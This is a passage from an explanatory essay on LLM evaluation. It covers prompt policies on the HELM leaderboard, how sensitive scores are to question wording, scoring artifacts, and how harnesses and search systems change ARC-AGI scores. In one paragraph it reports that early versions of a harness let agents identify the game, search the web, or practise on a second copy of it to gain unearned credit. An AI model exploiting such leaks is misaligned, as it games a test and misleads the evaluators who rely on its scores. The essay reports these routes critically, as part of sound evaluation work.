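HELM had already dealt with part of the problem. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) describes a leaderboard from March 2025 that used chain-of-thought prompts for both MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Aali and colleagues disclose that they used a configuration without chain of thought and ran the tests themselves where HELM had no matching scores. But a reader of their summary could easily conclude that all of HELM's published scores came from prompts that discouraged reasoning.

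The best of a model's five scores, which they call its "ceiling", is only a lower bound on C(M), and some of these bounds look quite low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never got above 84.0% on GSM8K, yet GPT-4, a much older model, scored 93.6% with chain of thought in a 2023 calibration study by Xiong and colleagues. The leaderboard study capped outputs below 200 tokens, which may have lowered scores by leaving room for only short solutions. The scoring program may also have misread some answers. Either way, the benefit of reasoning on these benchmarks may be larger than the leaderboard study found.

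### Newer models

The four named models date from May 2024 to February 2025. HELM's rankings will not show how their successors respond to structured prompts. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the project since 1 June 2026 and will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards.

The closest thing to a replication on newer models uses chess puzzles. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimizers on eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Every search began with the prompt "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The optimizers learned from 559 puzzles, and the researchers tested the resulting prompts on 559 others. Compared with the starting prompt, the optimized prompts raised scores for some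 combinations of model and optimizer, made no difference for others, and lowered scores for the rest.

The six included BFRS, MIPROv2 and GEPA (Genetic-Pareto). GEPA learns from written feedback as well as scores. After a failed puzzle, the feedback might read "The move was legal, but did not solve the tactic", followed by advice to look again at checks, captures and threats. A second language model uses these comments and the failed attempts to diagnose the errors and rewrite the prompt.

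GEPA also keeps every prompt that is best on some part of the problem set, even if its average is lower, and builds new prompts from those it keeps. Suppose prompt A solves 70 of 100 puzzles and prompt B solves 60, including ten endgames that A misses. A search that kept only the prompt with the highest average would drop B. GEPA keeps both, so a later prompt may combine their strengths.

A model's rank can depend on how it formats its answers. In the starting scores, GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor were effectively tied, solving 31.7% and 31.9% of the chess puzzles. But 9.0% of Muse Spark's moves counted as illegal, compared with 0.5% of Luna's, even though the prompt listed all the legal moves. Lesort and colleagues point out that badly formatted answers can cause such errors. A better formatting instruction might put Muse Spark clearly ahead without improving its chess.

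### Three ideas of a fair comparison

Evaluators disagree about which prompts a leaderboard should use. The choice changes which model leads in the one pair of models in the MMLU-Pro table. With HELM's fixed prompt, o3 Mini leads Claude by 0.8 points. When MIPROv2 optimizes the prompts for both models, Claude leads by 4.5 points. With each model's best prompt, Claude leads by 2.2.

The oldest policy is to give every model the same fixed prompt. Aali and colleagues quote HELM's founders, who wanted to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations". A fixed prompt measures what someone gets by typing that prompt without adjusting it, which is how many people use a model. The method takes few resources, and others can repeat it exactly.

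A leaderboard score also measures how well a model happens to fit the prompt and the program that reads the answers. The official GPQA prompt tells models to write "The correct answer is" followed by their choice. Xu and colleagues found that some models put the sentence in bold or in mathematical notation, which the official program couldn't read, so they had to rewrite the program. On MMLU-Pro, they found scores for Qwen2.5 72B ranging from 51.4% to 71.6% on three leaderboards, although each leaderboard could claim to treat all its models the same way.

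A second policy is to put equal effort into optimizing each model's prompt. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) recommends this for anyone choosing a model for an application, because optimization significantly changed the rankings in its experiments. The evidence is limited because the study used two optimizers, never repeated a search and left out reasoning models. It also kept the models' names secret, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

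Giving each model equal effort measures what a team could get from it with a particular optimizer and budget, but someone still has to decide what should be equal. In the chess study, a thousand calls cost $0.17 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and $1.92 with GPT-5.6 Luna, so equal dollar budgets would allow about eleven times as many trials with the cheaper model. Lesort and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the helper model to write prompts for all eight models, and it might write prompts that suit other Google models best. Repeating the searches with a helper from another company would test this.

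The third policy is to use the best known prompt for each model. It comes closest to measuring C(M), the most a model can do, and suits someone who will tune the prompt heavily anyway. But it rewards models whose supporters have searched harder for a good prompt. If one developer tries 50 equally good prompts on GPQA's test questions and another tries five, the first will report a score about 2.5 points higher on average even if the models are equally capable, again assuming independent errors.

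*One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested a one-sided version of this policy on a leaderboard for embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The leaderboard lets contributors specify their own prompts. When the researchers gave one model its best prompt and left the others on their defaults, its rank changed meaningfully. A contributor can get this advantage without cheating, simply by reporting the prompt that worked best when other contributors haven't looked for theirs.

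A company choosing between a few models can run the same optimizer on each one with its own data, which is worth the trouble because it will use the winning prompt afterwards. The people running a public leaderboard can't tune prompts for all of its hundreds of possible uses. The HELM results suggest that they can get most of the benefit from one short prompt that lets every model reason, if they allow enough tokens for the reasoning and check that their program can read the answers.

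## One question asked in many wordings

The study of HELM's leaderboard changed the instructions around each question but kept the benchmark's wording of the question itself. Users phrase the same request in many ways, and a model may answer one phrasing correctly and fail on another.

Researchers have known for years that trivial changes to a prompt can change a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting, such as the punctuation and capital letters around labels like "Passage" and "Answer". The median difference between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points, and in the most extreme case LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 points. *State of What Art?* (2024), by Mizrahi and colleagues, found that paraphrasing the instructions could change models' rankings as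 well as their scores, and called for evaluating models with many prompts. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased the benchmark questions themselves, which lowered most models' accuracy.

These studies mainly compared overall scores. In October 2026, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues at the University of Maryland looked at single questions instead. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* measured how often a model gets the same question right when the question is reworded without changing its meaning.

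### Accessibility

The accessibility of a question, A, is the probability that the model answers it correctly in a randomly chosen wording. The instructions, tools and scoring stay fixed, so A describes the model under that setup. If the model gets six of eight wordings right, the estimate of A is 0.75.

Now suppose the model gets k attempts at each question, each in a new wording. Two averages over the benchmark's questions are useful:

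Access@k = E[1 − (1 − A)^k]

Reliable@k = E[A^k]

Access@k is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, and Reliable@k is the chance that all of them do. With one attempt, both equal the average accessibility.

One model might always solve the same half of the questions and never the rest, while another might solve each question half the time.

| | Average accessibility | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
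|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic model | 50% | 97% | 3% |

The erratic model has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of failing all five attempts, and the same chance of succeeding on all five. A programmer whose tests catch every wrong answer should prefer the erratic model, because a few retries will solve nearly every question. A company that sends answers straight to customers should prefer the steady model, provided the company can limit its use to the questions the model solves.

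### How much depends on the wording

GPT-4.1-mini produced the wordings by paraphrasing each question according to a hint, such as to reorder the clauses or use a more polite tone. Software removed near copies. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini checked that the meaning was unchanged, and a smaller model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human annotators agreed with this filter on 97% to 98% of the 1,072 pairs they examined.

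The study tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks, with built-in reasoning switched off. Every question had at least five wordings, and the median was between seven and ten. The table gives the median result across models. BFCL, the only benchmark not mentioned earlier, tests whether a model calls software tools correctly.

| Benchmark | Right in the original wording | Right in at least one | Right in all | Depends on wording |
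|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 49.3% | 76.6% | 18.5% | 55.0% |
| MMLU | 70.6% | 87.2% | 46.1% | 37.0% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 93.4% | 68.9% | 23.6% |
| BFCL | 74.2% | 84.1% | 58.2% | 23.5% |
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 97.8% | 77.8% | 19.7% |
| SimpleQA | 2.9% | 6.5% | 0.5% | 6.0% |

The last column counts questions that a model got right in some wordings and wrong in others, including questions that it nearly always gets right. If A is 0.95, the chance of at least one failure in seven wordings is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%, and testing more wordings would raise it.

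A stricter count includes only questions on which the original wording gave the opposite result from most of the other versions. For the median model, this happened on 11.3% of MMLU questions and 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions. These questions would mislead someone studying a model's mistakes one by one.

### Models with the same average

Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility on a benchmark differed by at most two points. In 53% of these pairs, one model scored higher on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5.

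That figure is less surprising than it looks, because with two attempts

Access@2 + Reliable@2 = 2 × average accessibility

If two models have the same average, a lead on one measure must therefore come with an equal deficit on the other, even if the lead is small and due to chance. The rule isn't exact for five attempts, but the same tendency exists. A better guide is the number of pairs with a gap of at least two points in each direction. There were 11, and in eight of them both gaps were statistically significant.

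Some of these gaps are large. On MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B and its successor LLaMA-3.1 8B had almost the same average, but the older model was 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5. On BFCL, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini beat the small Qwen-3 1.7B by 9.6 points on Reliable@5 but trailed it by 6.8 points on Access@5. The Qwen model needed 28% more attempts on average for the questions it could solve.

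The ordinary benchmark score doesn't settle such comparisons either. In 40 of 164 pairs of models within three points of each other on accuracy, the more accurate model had fewer questions that it answered correctly in every wording. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of those 40 pairs.

### Rewording and resampling

Answers also vary when the prompt stays the same. To compare this variation with the effect of wording, Faghih and colleagues gave four models questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K in seven wordings each, and drew five answers per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness significantly more often than two answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness 17.2% of the time across wordings and 6.6% of the time within the same wording.

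Apart from sampling error, the direction of this result is guaranteed. Suppose a question has many wordings, and the model always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the others. If one wording is chosen at random and used five times, the answers are all right or all wrong, so Access@5 and Reliable@5 are both 50%. If a wording is chosen at random for each answer, they are 97% and 3%, as for the erratic model. Rewording adds a source of variation without removing any, so only the size of the difference is informative.

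Trying five wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered Reliable@5 by 0.5 to 11.3 points. An evaluator who repeats a single prompt will therefore tend to underestimate what the model can do and overestimate how dependable it is.

### What prompts and reasoning changed

Faghih and colleagues also measured accessibility before and after changing how they prompted or ran a model. They tried step-by-step prompting on 21 models and the optimizers GEPA and MIPROv2 on five, and they switched on built-in reasoning in six sizes of Qwen3. The last column shows what share of questions rose in accessibility and what share fell.

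| Change | Benchmark | Average accessibility | Access@5 | Reliable@5 | Rose / fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | TruthfulQA | 42.8 → 43.1% | 57.2 → 57.4% | 29.4 → 30.2% | 21% / 20% |
| Optimized prompt | TruthfulQA | 46.2 → 54.6% | 68.8 → 74.5% | 24.4 → 33.8% | 40% / 18% |
| Optimized prompt | GSM8K | 86.0 → 84.2% | 96.4 → 95.9% | 67.6 → 64.6% | 11% / 18% |
| Reasoning on | TruthfulQA | 39.3 → 52.2% | 63.8 → 75.4% | 17.7 → 28.8% | 47% / 16% |
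| Reasoning on | GSM8K | 87.5 → 91.6% | 95.9 → 97.1% | 73.9 → 81.4% | 20% / 7% |
| Reasoning on | MMLU | 70.7 → 67.9% | 84.4 → 87.2% | 54.7 → 44.9% | 25% / 32% |

Step-by-step prompting hardly changed the averages, but about 41% of questions became easier or harder. Some of that is noise, since accessibility changed on 5.5% to 11.6% of questions when the researchers reran four model configurations on GSM8K with identical settings. The noise may be larger on TruthfulQA, where answers are less stable, but it would have to be several times larger to explain the whole shift. The prompt probably helped on some questions and hurt on about as many others.

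On TruthfulQA, the optimized prompts made successes more widespread and more dependable, raising Reliable@5 more than Access@5. On GSM8K, where the models already scored 92%, the prompts slightly hurt performance. GEPA's prompt for Gemma-3 4B made 35% of the questions less accessible.

Reasoning improved both measures on every benchmark tested except MMLU, where Access@5 rose by 2.8 points but Reliable@5 fell by 9.8. Qwen3-8B's ordinary score rose by 6.2 points, which would count as progress on a leaderboard, but the share of questions it got right in every wording fell by 4.4 points.

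The group had tried a structured prompt of its own in July. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) told models to paraphrase a question several times before answering it. Six of seven models then got more SimpleQA questions right, but most of them also gave many more wrong answers because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of all questions, and its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1 improved from 39.4% to 41.8% correct with almost no extra errors.

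### What can be reached and what users get

Searching over prompts for high scores estimates the best performance a model can reach. Ordinary users type a question once, in their own words, and get performance closer to the average across wordings. *State of What Art?* recommends the average over many prompts for measuring robustness and each model's best prompt for choosing a model to build a product on. A product developer can fix the instructions in advance, though customers will still word their own requests. A safety evaluator may need either quantity, depending on the risk.

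The best single prompt may not solve every question that Access@k counts. Suppose one wording style solves half the questions and another solves the other half. A search for a single style can then reach only 50%, although every question is solvable in one of the two. To get the rest, a user has to try both styles and recognise the right answer.

Accessibility further supports Gwern's rule that one failure proves little. When the median model failed a GSM8K problem in its original wording, it solved the problem in at least one other wording 64% of the time, and in most wordings 28% of the time. Lucky guesses are rare on these problems because the model has to produce a number.

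On MMLU, a program that guessed at random among four options would be right at least once in seven wordings on 87% of questions (1 − 0.75⁷), about the same as the median model's 87.2%. The models clearly aren't guessing on many questions, since they get 46% right in every wording. They also tend to repeat their errors, which random guessing wouldn't do. Still, luck may account for some of the successes beyond that 46%.

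### The scoring objection

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. One common method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, instead of having it write a reply. Another looks for matching words, so "Fifty years" gets only partial credit when the answer key has "50 years". Such methods count a change in the form of an answer as a change in ability.

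They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the answers by meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with probability scoring and 0.5 points with Gemini's grading. The average rank correlation between templates for four open models was 0.30 with probability scoring and 0.92 with Gemini's grading. Sclar and colleagues had used probability scoring and text matching, so the largest differences they found may be largely due to the scoring.

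Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, provide further evidence against probability scoring. They trained an English model and a Spanish model on the same text, one in the original and the other in translation. On an easier set of science questions, the English model led by 5.3 points when the evaluators compared the probabilities of the answer options, but the two were level when the models wrote out their answers.

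However, a steady average can hide changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues' templates changed the instructions and the option labels but not the questions. When people graded a sample of the answers, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of questions, and for 52% on GPQA. So the result depended on the template for about a quarter of the questions, which is similar to what Faghih and colleagues report for several benchmarks.

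The two claims are compatible because gains and losses can cancel out. In the July study, Qwen-3 1.7B got 16.9% of TruthfulQA questions right both in the original wording and by majority vote over all the wordings, yet its grade changed on 23% of questions.

The scoring objection applies less to some of the October study's benchmarks than to others. The study checked mathematics with software that recognises equivalent expressions, and Hua and colleagues found that careful scoring of this kind gives stable results. For open questions it used several model judges and kept only the answers on which they agreed. For MMLU a program extracted the chosen option from the reply, so the objection still applies there. Extraction errors may explain part of the drop in reliability with reasoning, particularly as the largest model, Qwen3-32B, lost 23.2 points in the share of questions it got right in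 every wording. Regrading those replies with a model judge would test this.

Small errors also add up across wordings. If a grader independently misgrades 1% of answers, about 7% of perfectly stable questions with seven versions will appear to depend on the wording. If 2.5% of paraphrases change the question's meaning, about 14% of questions with six paraphrases will have at least one faulty version. These errors barely affect the average accessibility but can noticeably reduce the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording.

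The July study shows that strict filtering of paraphrases matters more for stronger models. Its original filter used one model to check paraphrases of GSM8K problems. Adding GPT-5 as a second checker cut the share of problems on which GPT-4.1-mini's result for the original wording differed from its majority result across wordings, from 2.7% to 1.4%. For GPT-3.5, the share stayed near 13%. The October study already used the stricter filter.

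Loose paraphrasing may explain part of a much larger effect reported by Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) in *The Wording Effect*. The paper used a model judge to grade answers and compared the share of problems answered correctly in every wording with the share answered correctly in at least one. The gap averaged 74.7 points. The wordings included stories told to a chef or an athlete, and no person checked whether they kept the original meaning. One rewrite turned the facts of a problem into questions, such as "How much less thick is the third book than the second book?" The model replied that it didn't have enough information, which may well have been correct.

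### Small models and short paraphrases

Most of the models in the Maryland study were open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the newest OpenAI model was GPT-5.4-Mini. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were generally more consistent, so the shares for today's strongest models could be much lower, though probably not zero. Janeiro and colleagues cite a benchmark, Brittlebench, on which changes to the prompt that preserved its meaning lowered frontier models' scores by up to 12%.

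The paraphrases were also short and written by a language model, whereas real users make spelling mistakes, leave out context and write in other languages. The study did not vary the wording of a long structured prompt. Goedecke tested one version of Piper's photo protocol, and Schoenegger and colleagues tested one version of each forecasting prompt, so part of any measured effect may come from the exact wording rather than the steps it describes.

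An evaluator could separate the two by running several wordings of each protocol on the same questions. If all the wordings beat the plain prompt, the steps probably caused the improvement. Adding wordings need not take more compute if the evaluator uses fewer questions. Faghih and colleagues found that running two wordings on half the questions took the same compute as one conventional run. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, this was nearly always enough to estimate average accessibility, Access@2 and Reliable@2 to within five points.

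## Search systems and harnesses on ARC-AGI puzzles

Asking a question in several wordings helps only if someone can recognise the right answer. Some developers have written software that collects many attempts at a problem and then chooses among them. Other software controls what a model remembers during a long task. In both cases, a program does much of the elicitation that the prompt used to do.

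The ARC-AGI puzzles show how large the effect can be. François Chollet published the first set in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns new skills. He later co-founded ARC Prize, a nonprofit that maintains the series and runs a leaderboard. ARC Prize tests new models on "semi-private" puzzles, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the AI companies' servers.

### A puzzle about spaceships

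An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in each pair. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right within two guesses.

In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Johan Land (2026) describes a puzzle whose shapes look like small spaceships with coloured particles inside, near the exhaust. The rule is to move the particles to the outside of the nose, so that the ship grows in its direction of travel. A person can see this from three examples, but Land's system failed in all 29 attempts. The puzzle is difficult because many rules fit the examples, and most of them give the wrong answer on the new grid.

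### 29 attempts and three judges

Land, an independent researcher, built his system from three commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 makes 21 of the 29 attempts, Google's Gemini 3 makes seven and Claude Opus 4.5 makes one. They receive the puzzle in different forms:

- In eight attempts, the model reads the grids as rows of numbers and writes out the answer.
- In ten, it sees a picture of the grids. Land draws the picture slightly distorted, because exact drawings worked worse, possibly by leading the models to read them cell by cell.
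- In eleven, it writes a program that converts one grid into the other. In most of these it can also run the program and correct it.

If the first eight attempts largely agree, the software skips the rest. Otherwise it puts all the attempts and their reasoning into one long prompt and gives it to three separate runs of GPT-5.2 that act as judges. Each judge picks a first and second choice, worth two points and one point. A judge may also combine parts of several attempts into a new answer. The two grids with the most points become the system's guesses.

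On one puzzle, twelve attempts gave the same wrong grid, eight gave another wrong grid and only one was right. The attempts agreed on the main rule and differed only in how they treated the edge of the grid. The judges noticed this and used the two guesses to cover both possibilities. They did worse on a puzzle in which water flows downwards and the new grid adds walls. Most attempts ignored the walls, and the judges accepted those attempts.

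ARC Prize announced the official result on 3 February 2026. The system solved 72.9% of the semi-private puzzles at $38.99 per puzzle, the highest score on the leaderboard. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90, and Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.40. The elicitation gap over GPT-5.2 was 20 points, and the system cost about 20 times as much per puzzle. Land's abstract also lists Gemini 3 Pro as a standalone model at 54.0%, but his table shows that this score came from another company's system built around the model.

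Land's results on the public puzzles show roughly where the gain came from. These puzzles contain 167 grids to solve.

| How the system chooses its two guesses | Grids solved |
|---|---|
| The two most common answers | 120 (71.9%) |
| Judges choose among the attempts | 127 (76.0%) |
| Judges may also combine attempts | 128 (76.6%) |
| At least one attempt was right | 144 (86.2%) |

A simple vote would have done nearly as well as the judges, so most of the gain over a single model must come from making many attempts. It is less clear how much the different forms contributed. Among the 130 grids on which all 29 attempts ran, six were solved only from pictures and seven only by programs, which suggests that variety helped. But even if all 29 attempts had taken the same form, one group would have solved some grids that the others missed, just by luck. Land didn't run a control with an equal inference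 budget, in which all 29 attempts used the same plain request. A full run cost him about $2,400.

The instructions to the models are close to a plain prompt. Land had tried telling them to identify the objects, describe the transformation and then apply it, and had also tried suggesting common patterns such as symmetry. He says the more prescriptive the prompt was, the worse the system did on the hardest puzzles. He thinks the models spent their effort following the template, which also made their attempts too similar. He reports no scores for these trials, so this is a developer's impression, though it fits the results of the tests of step-by-step prompts on reasoning models.

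His system still proposes, compares and selects, like the prompt that did so badly in forecasting. But it proposes in separate runs, so an early mistake in one attempt can't influence the others.

Its lead ended later in February, when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses extra computation on each answer, reached 84.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 90.4% for Claude Opus 5 the same month. Land had written that the gap between such a system and its best single model would probably narrow as models improved.

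### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the fixed puzzles with games. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that the model receives a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a list of available actions, such as moving in a direction or clicking a cell. Nobody tells it what the objects are, what the actions do or how to complete a level.

In the game s5i5, for example, clicking certain cells lengthens, shortens or rotates coloured mechanisms elsewhere on the grid. A player has to discover which cell does what, then find a sequence of clicks that completes the level. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways.

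The score rewards economy as well as success. If a human needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model earns about (h/a)² for it, and nothing if it never finishes. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a game has six levels, and a model completes the first three with twice as many actions as a human. Its score is

(1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 7%

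so a very low score can hide a fair amount of success. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%.

The scoring seems to have become a little more generous since then. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, h was originally the second-best result among ten first-time players, and a level could earn at most 1. ARC Prize now describes h as the median among players who finished the level, and *Schema* (2026) gives a maximum of 1.15 per level, so a fast level can make up for a slow one. Scores from March may therefore not be strictly comparable with later ones.

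### Astra on two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the day the model launched. The best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but it loses its hidden reasoning after each move. One of its notes for s5i5 begins "9−=(39,4)", which apparently records the cell that shortens the mechanism in colour 9. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing context. It preserves the hidden reasoning between moves, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a compressed version (compaction).

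The model, the games and the scoring stayed the same, and ARC Prize doesn't give models a code interpreter or web search by default. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the score and cost at each setting for reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
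| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort for both, the difference is 35.9 points, and at low effort it is 80.5 points. Each score comes from a single run, but these gaps are too large to be due to chance. With 55 semi-private games, a score near 63% has a 95% interval of at most about ±13 points.

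The better harness was also cheaper at every setting. A model uses more tokens when it has to work out the game again before each move. In the cases that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Even so, the run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $20 for each game they tried.

With the Standard harness, Astra did better with reasoning switched off than at low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Without hidden reasoning, the model may have put more of its working into the notes, which the harness does keep.

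### Which score is the model's?

ARC Prize calls the Standard result the "apples-to-apples" comparison because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. On that view, the test also measures how well a model keeps notes.

OpenAI had objected to the official harness two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). That harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI argues that tests should include both features because it trains its models to work with them and uses them in ChatGPT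 and its coding agent, Codex.

There are good arguments for this. Customers normally use the model with these features on. Human testers also remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so a harness that keeps the model's reasoning arguably makes the test more like theirs. Using the same interface can also give some models an advantage over others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, one point in dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older kind of interface for OpenAI's model that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

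The critics' main complaint is about a comparison that spread after Astra's launch, between its 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had published the comparison itself. Splitting the difference in the usual way gives

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

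so about 40% of the apparent progress between the two models came from changing the harness. The missing number is Sol's score on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter. The like-for-like gain of 54.9 points is still enormous.

TNW also argues that an assembled system achieved the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. This argument is less convincing, since TNW accepts that any developer can use the same features. It quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complain of "benchmaxxing", or repeating a test under different conditions until the score improves. But ARC Prize published all twelve results, so readers can see which conditions produced each score. It also said that it was not claiming Astra is AGI, regardless of the harness.

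The rules have changed as a result. At launch, the official leaderboard allowed no special harnesses. By late November, ARC Prize's testing policy allowed both kinds of result, clearly labeled. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists Provider Adapter runs for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as well. The policy also caps the cost of each run at $10,000, although all of Astra's runs cost more.

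### When the harness supplies the solution

Some harnesses contain information about the games, which retained reasoning does not. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a harness built by hand for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness's builders had already done the part of the work that ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test.

Chollet rules out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that were available to every user and not developed for the test. He admits that different companies' settings may not be equivalent, but thinks this is acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost.

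Many systems fall between these cases. NVIDIA reports that its agent AVO, running on Claude Opus 5, completed all 183 levels of the public games with a score of 100%. Opus 5 alone had scored about 30% in ARC Prize's test. NVIDIA first built AVO to speed up code for its chips, which is good evidence that it isn't just a solver for these games. But NVIDIA drew on VISTA, an earlier system for ARC-AGI-3, for AVO's interface to the games, and it warns against treating the difference in scores as a measure of AVO's contribution.

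The best check is to run the finished harness on games its builders have never seen. Results on the public games can't replace that test, and it is unclear whether the public or semi-private games are harder. ARC Prize says in its policy that it expects higher scores on the semi-private games, but it described the public games as easier in its original paper, and Sol did better on the public ones.

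A harness can also leak answers by accident. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) describes early versions of its system that exposed enough information for an agent to find out which game it was playing, search the web, or start a second copy of the game to practise on. An agent that practised on a second copy would get credit for solving a level in few actions when it had used many. Rodionov closed these routes before running the experiments in the paper.

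A developer can build preparation for the test into the model itself, so leaving out the harness doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar puzzles but don't show that it happened.

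### Do elaborate harnesses beat simple ones?

Rodionov ran one of the few experiments that add parts to a harness one at a time. In all four versions, a coding agent could run programs and save files. In the simplest, the agent had to keep a written description of how the game works. The second version also required it to turn that description into a working simulation. The third added repeated prompts to simplify the simulation, and the fourth required the agent to check that the simulation reproduced every move recorded so far. With this check, the agent tries to disprove its own account of the game, since one wrong prediction shows that it has misunderstood the game.

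| Model and effort | Description | + Simulation | + Simplifying | + Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The full version scored highest every time, 2 to 13 points above the simplest, but it used far more tokens. Requiring a simulation without the check lowered GPT-5.5's score at both settings. Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 at the same effort raised scores more, by 18 to 32 points depending on the version and setting. Each figure comes from one run on 25 public games, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

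Rodionov then tried GPT-5.6 Sol. At maximum effort, the simplest version completed every public level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The same model had scored 13.3% on these games in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for it in another harness. These are separate experiments, and Sol came out after the games became public, but the results suggest that memory and the ability to run code raise scores greatly on this benchmark, while extra procedure adds much less.

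An entry to ARC Prize's own competition provides similar evidence. Competitors must run their systems offline on a single processor and finish the whole set of puzzles within nine hours. ARC Prize reports that one of the three winning entries in the first round of milestone prizes had its best run with all its extra machinery turned off.

Results on longer and more practical tasks are similar. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. People often ask whether METR's figures are too low because it uses its own general harnesses instead of Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these tuned harnesses with METR's own.

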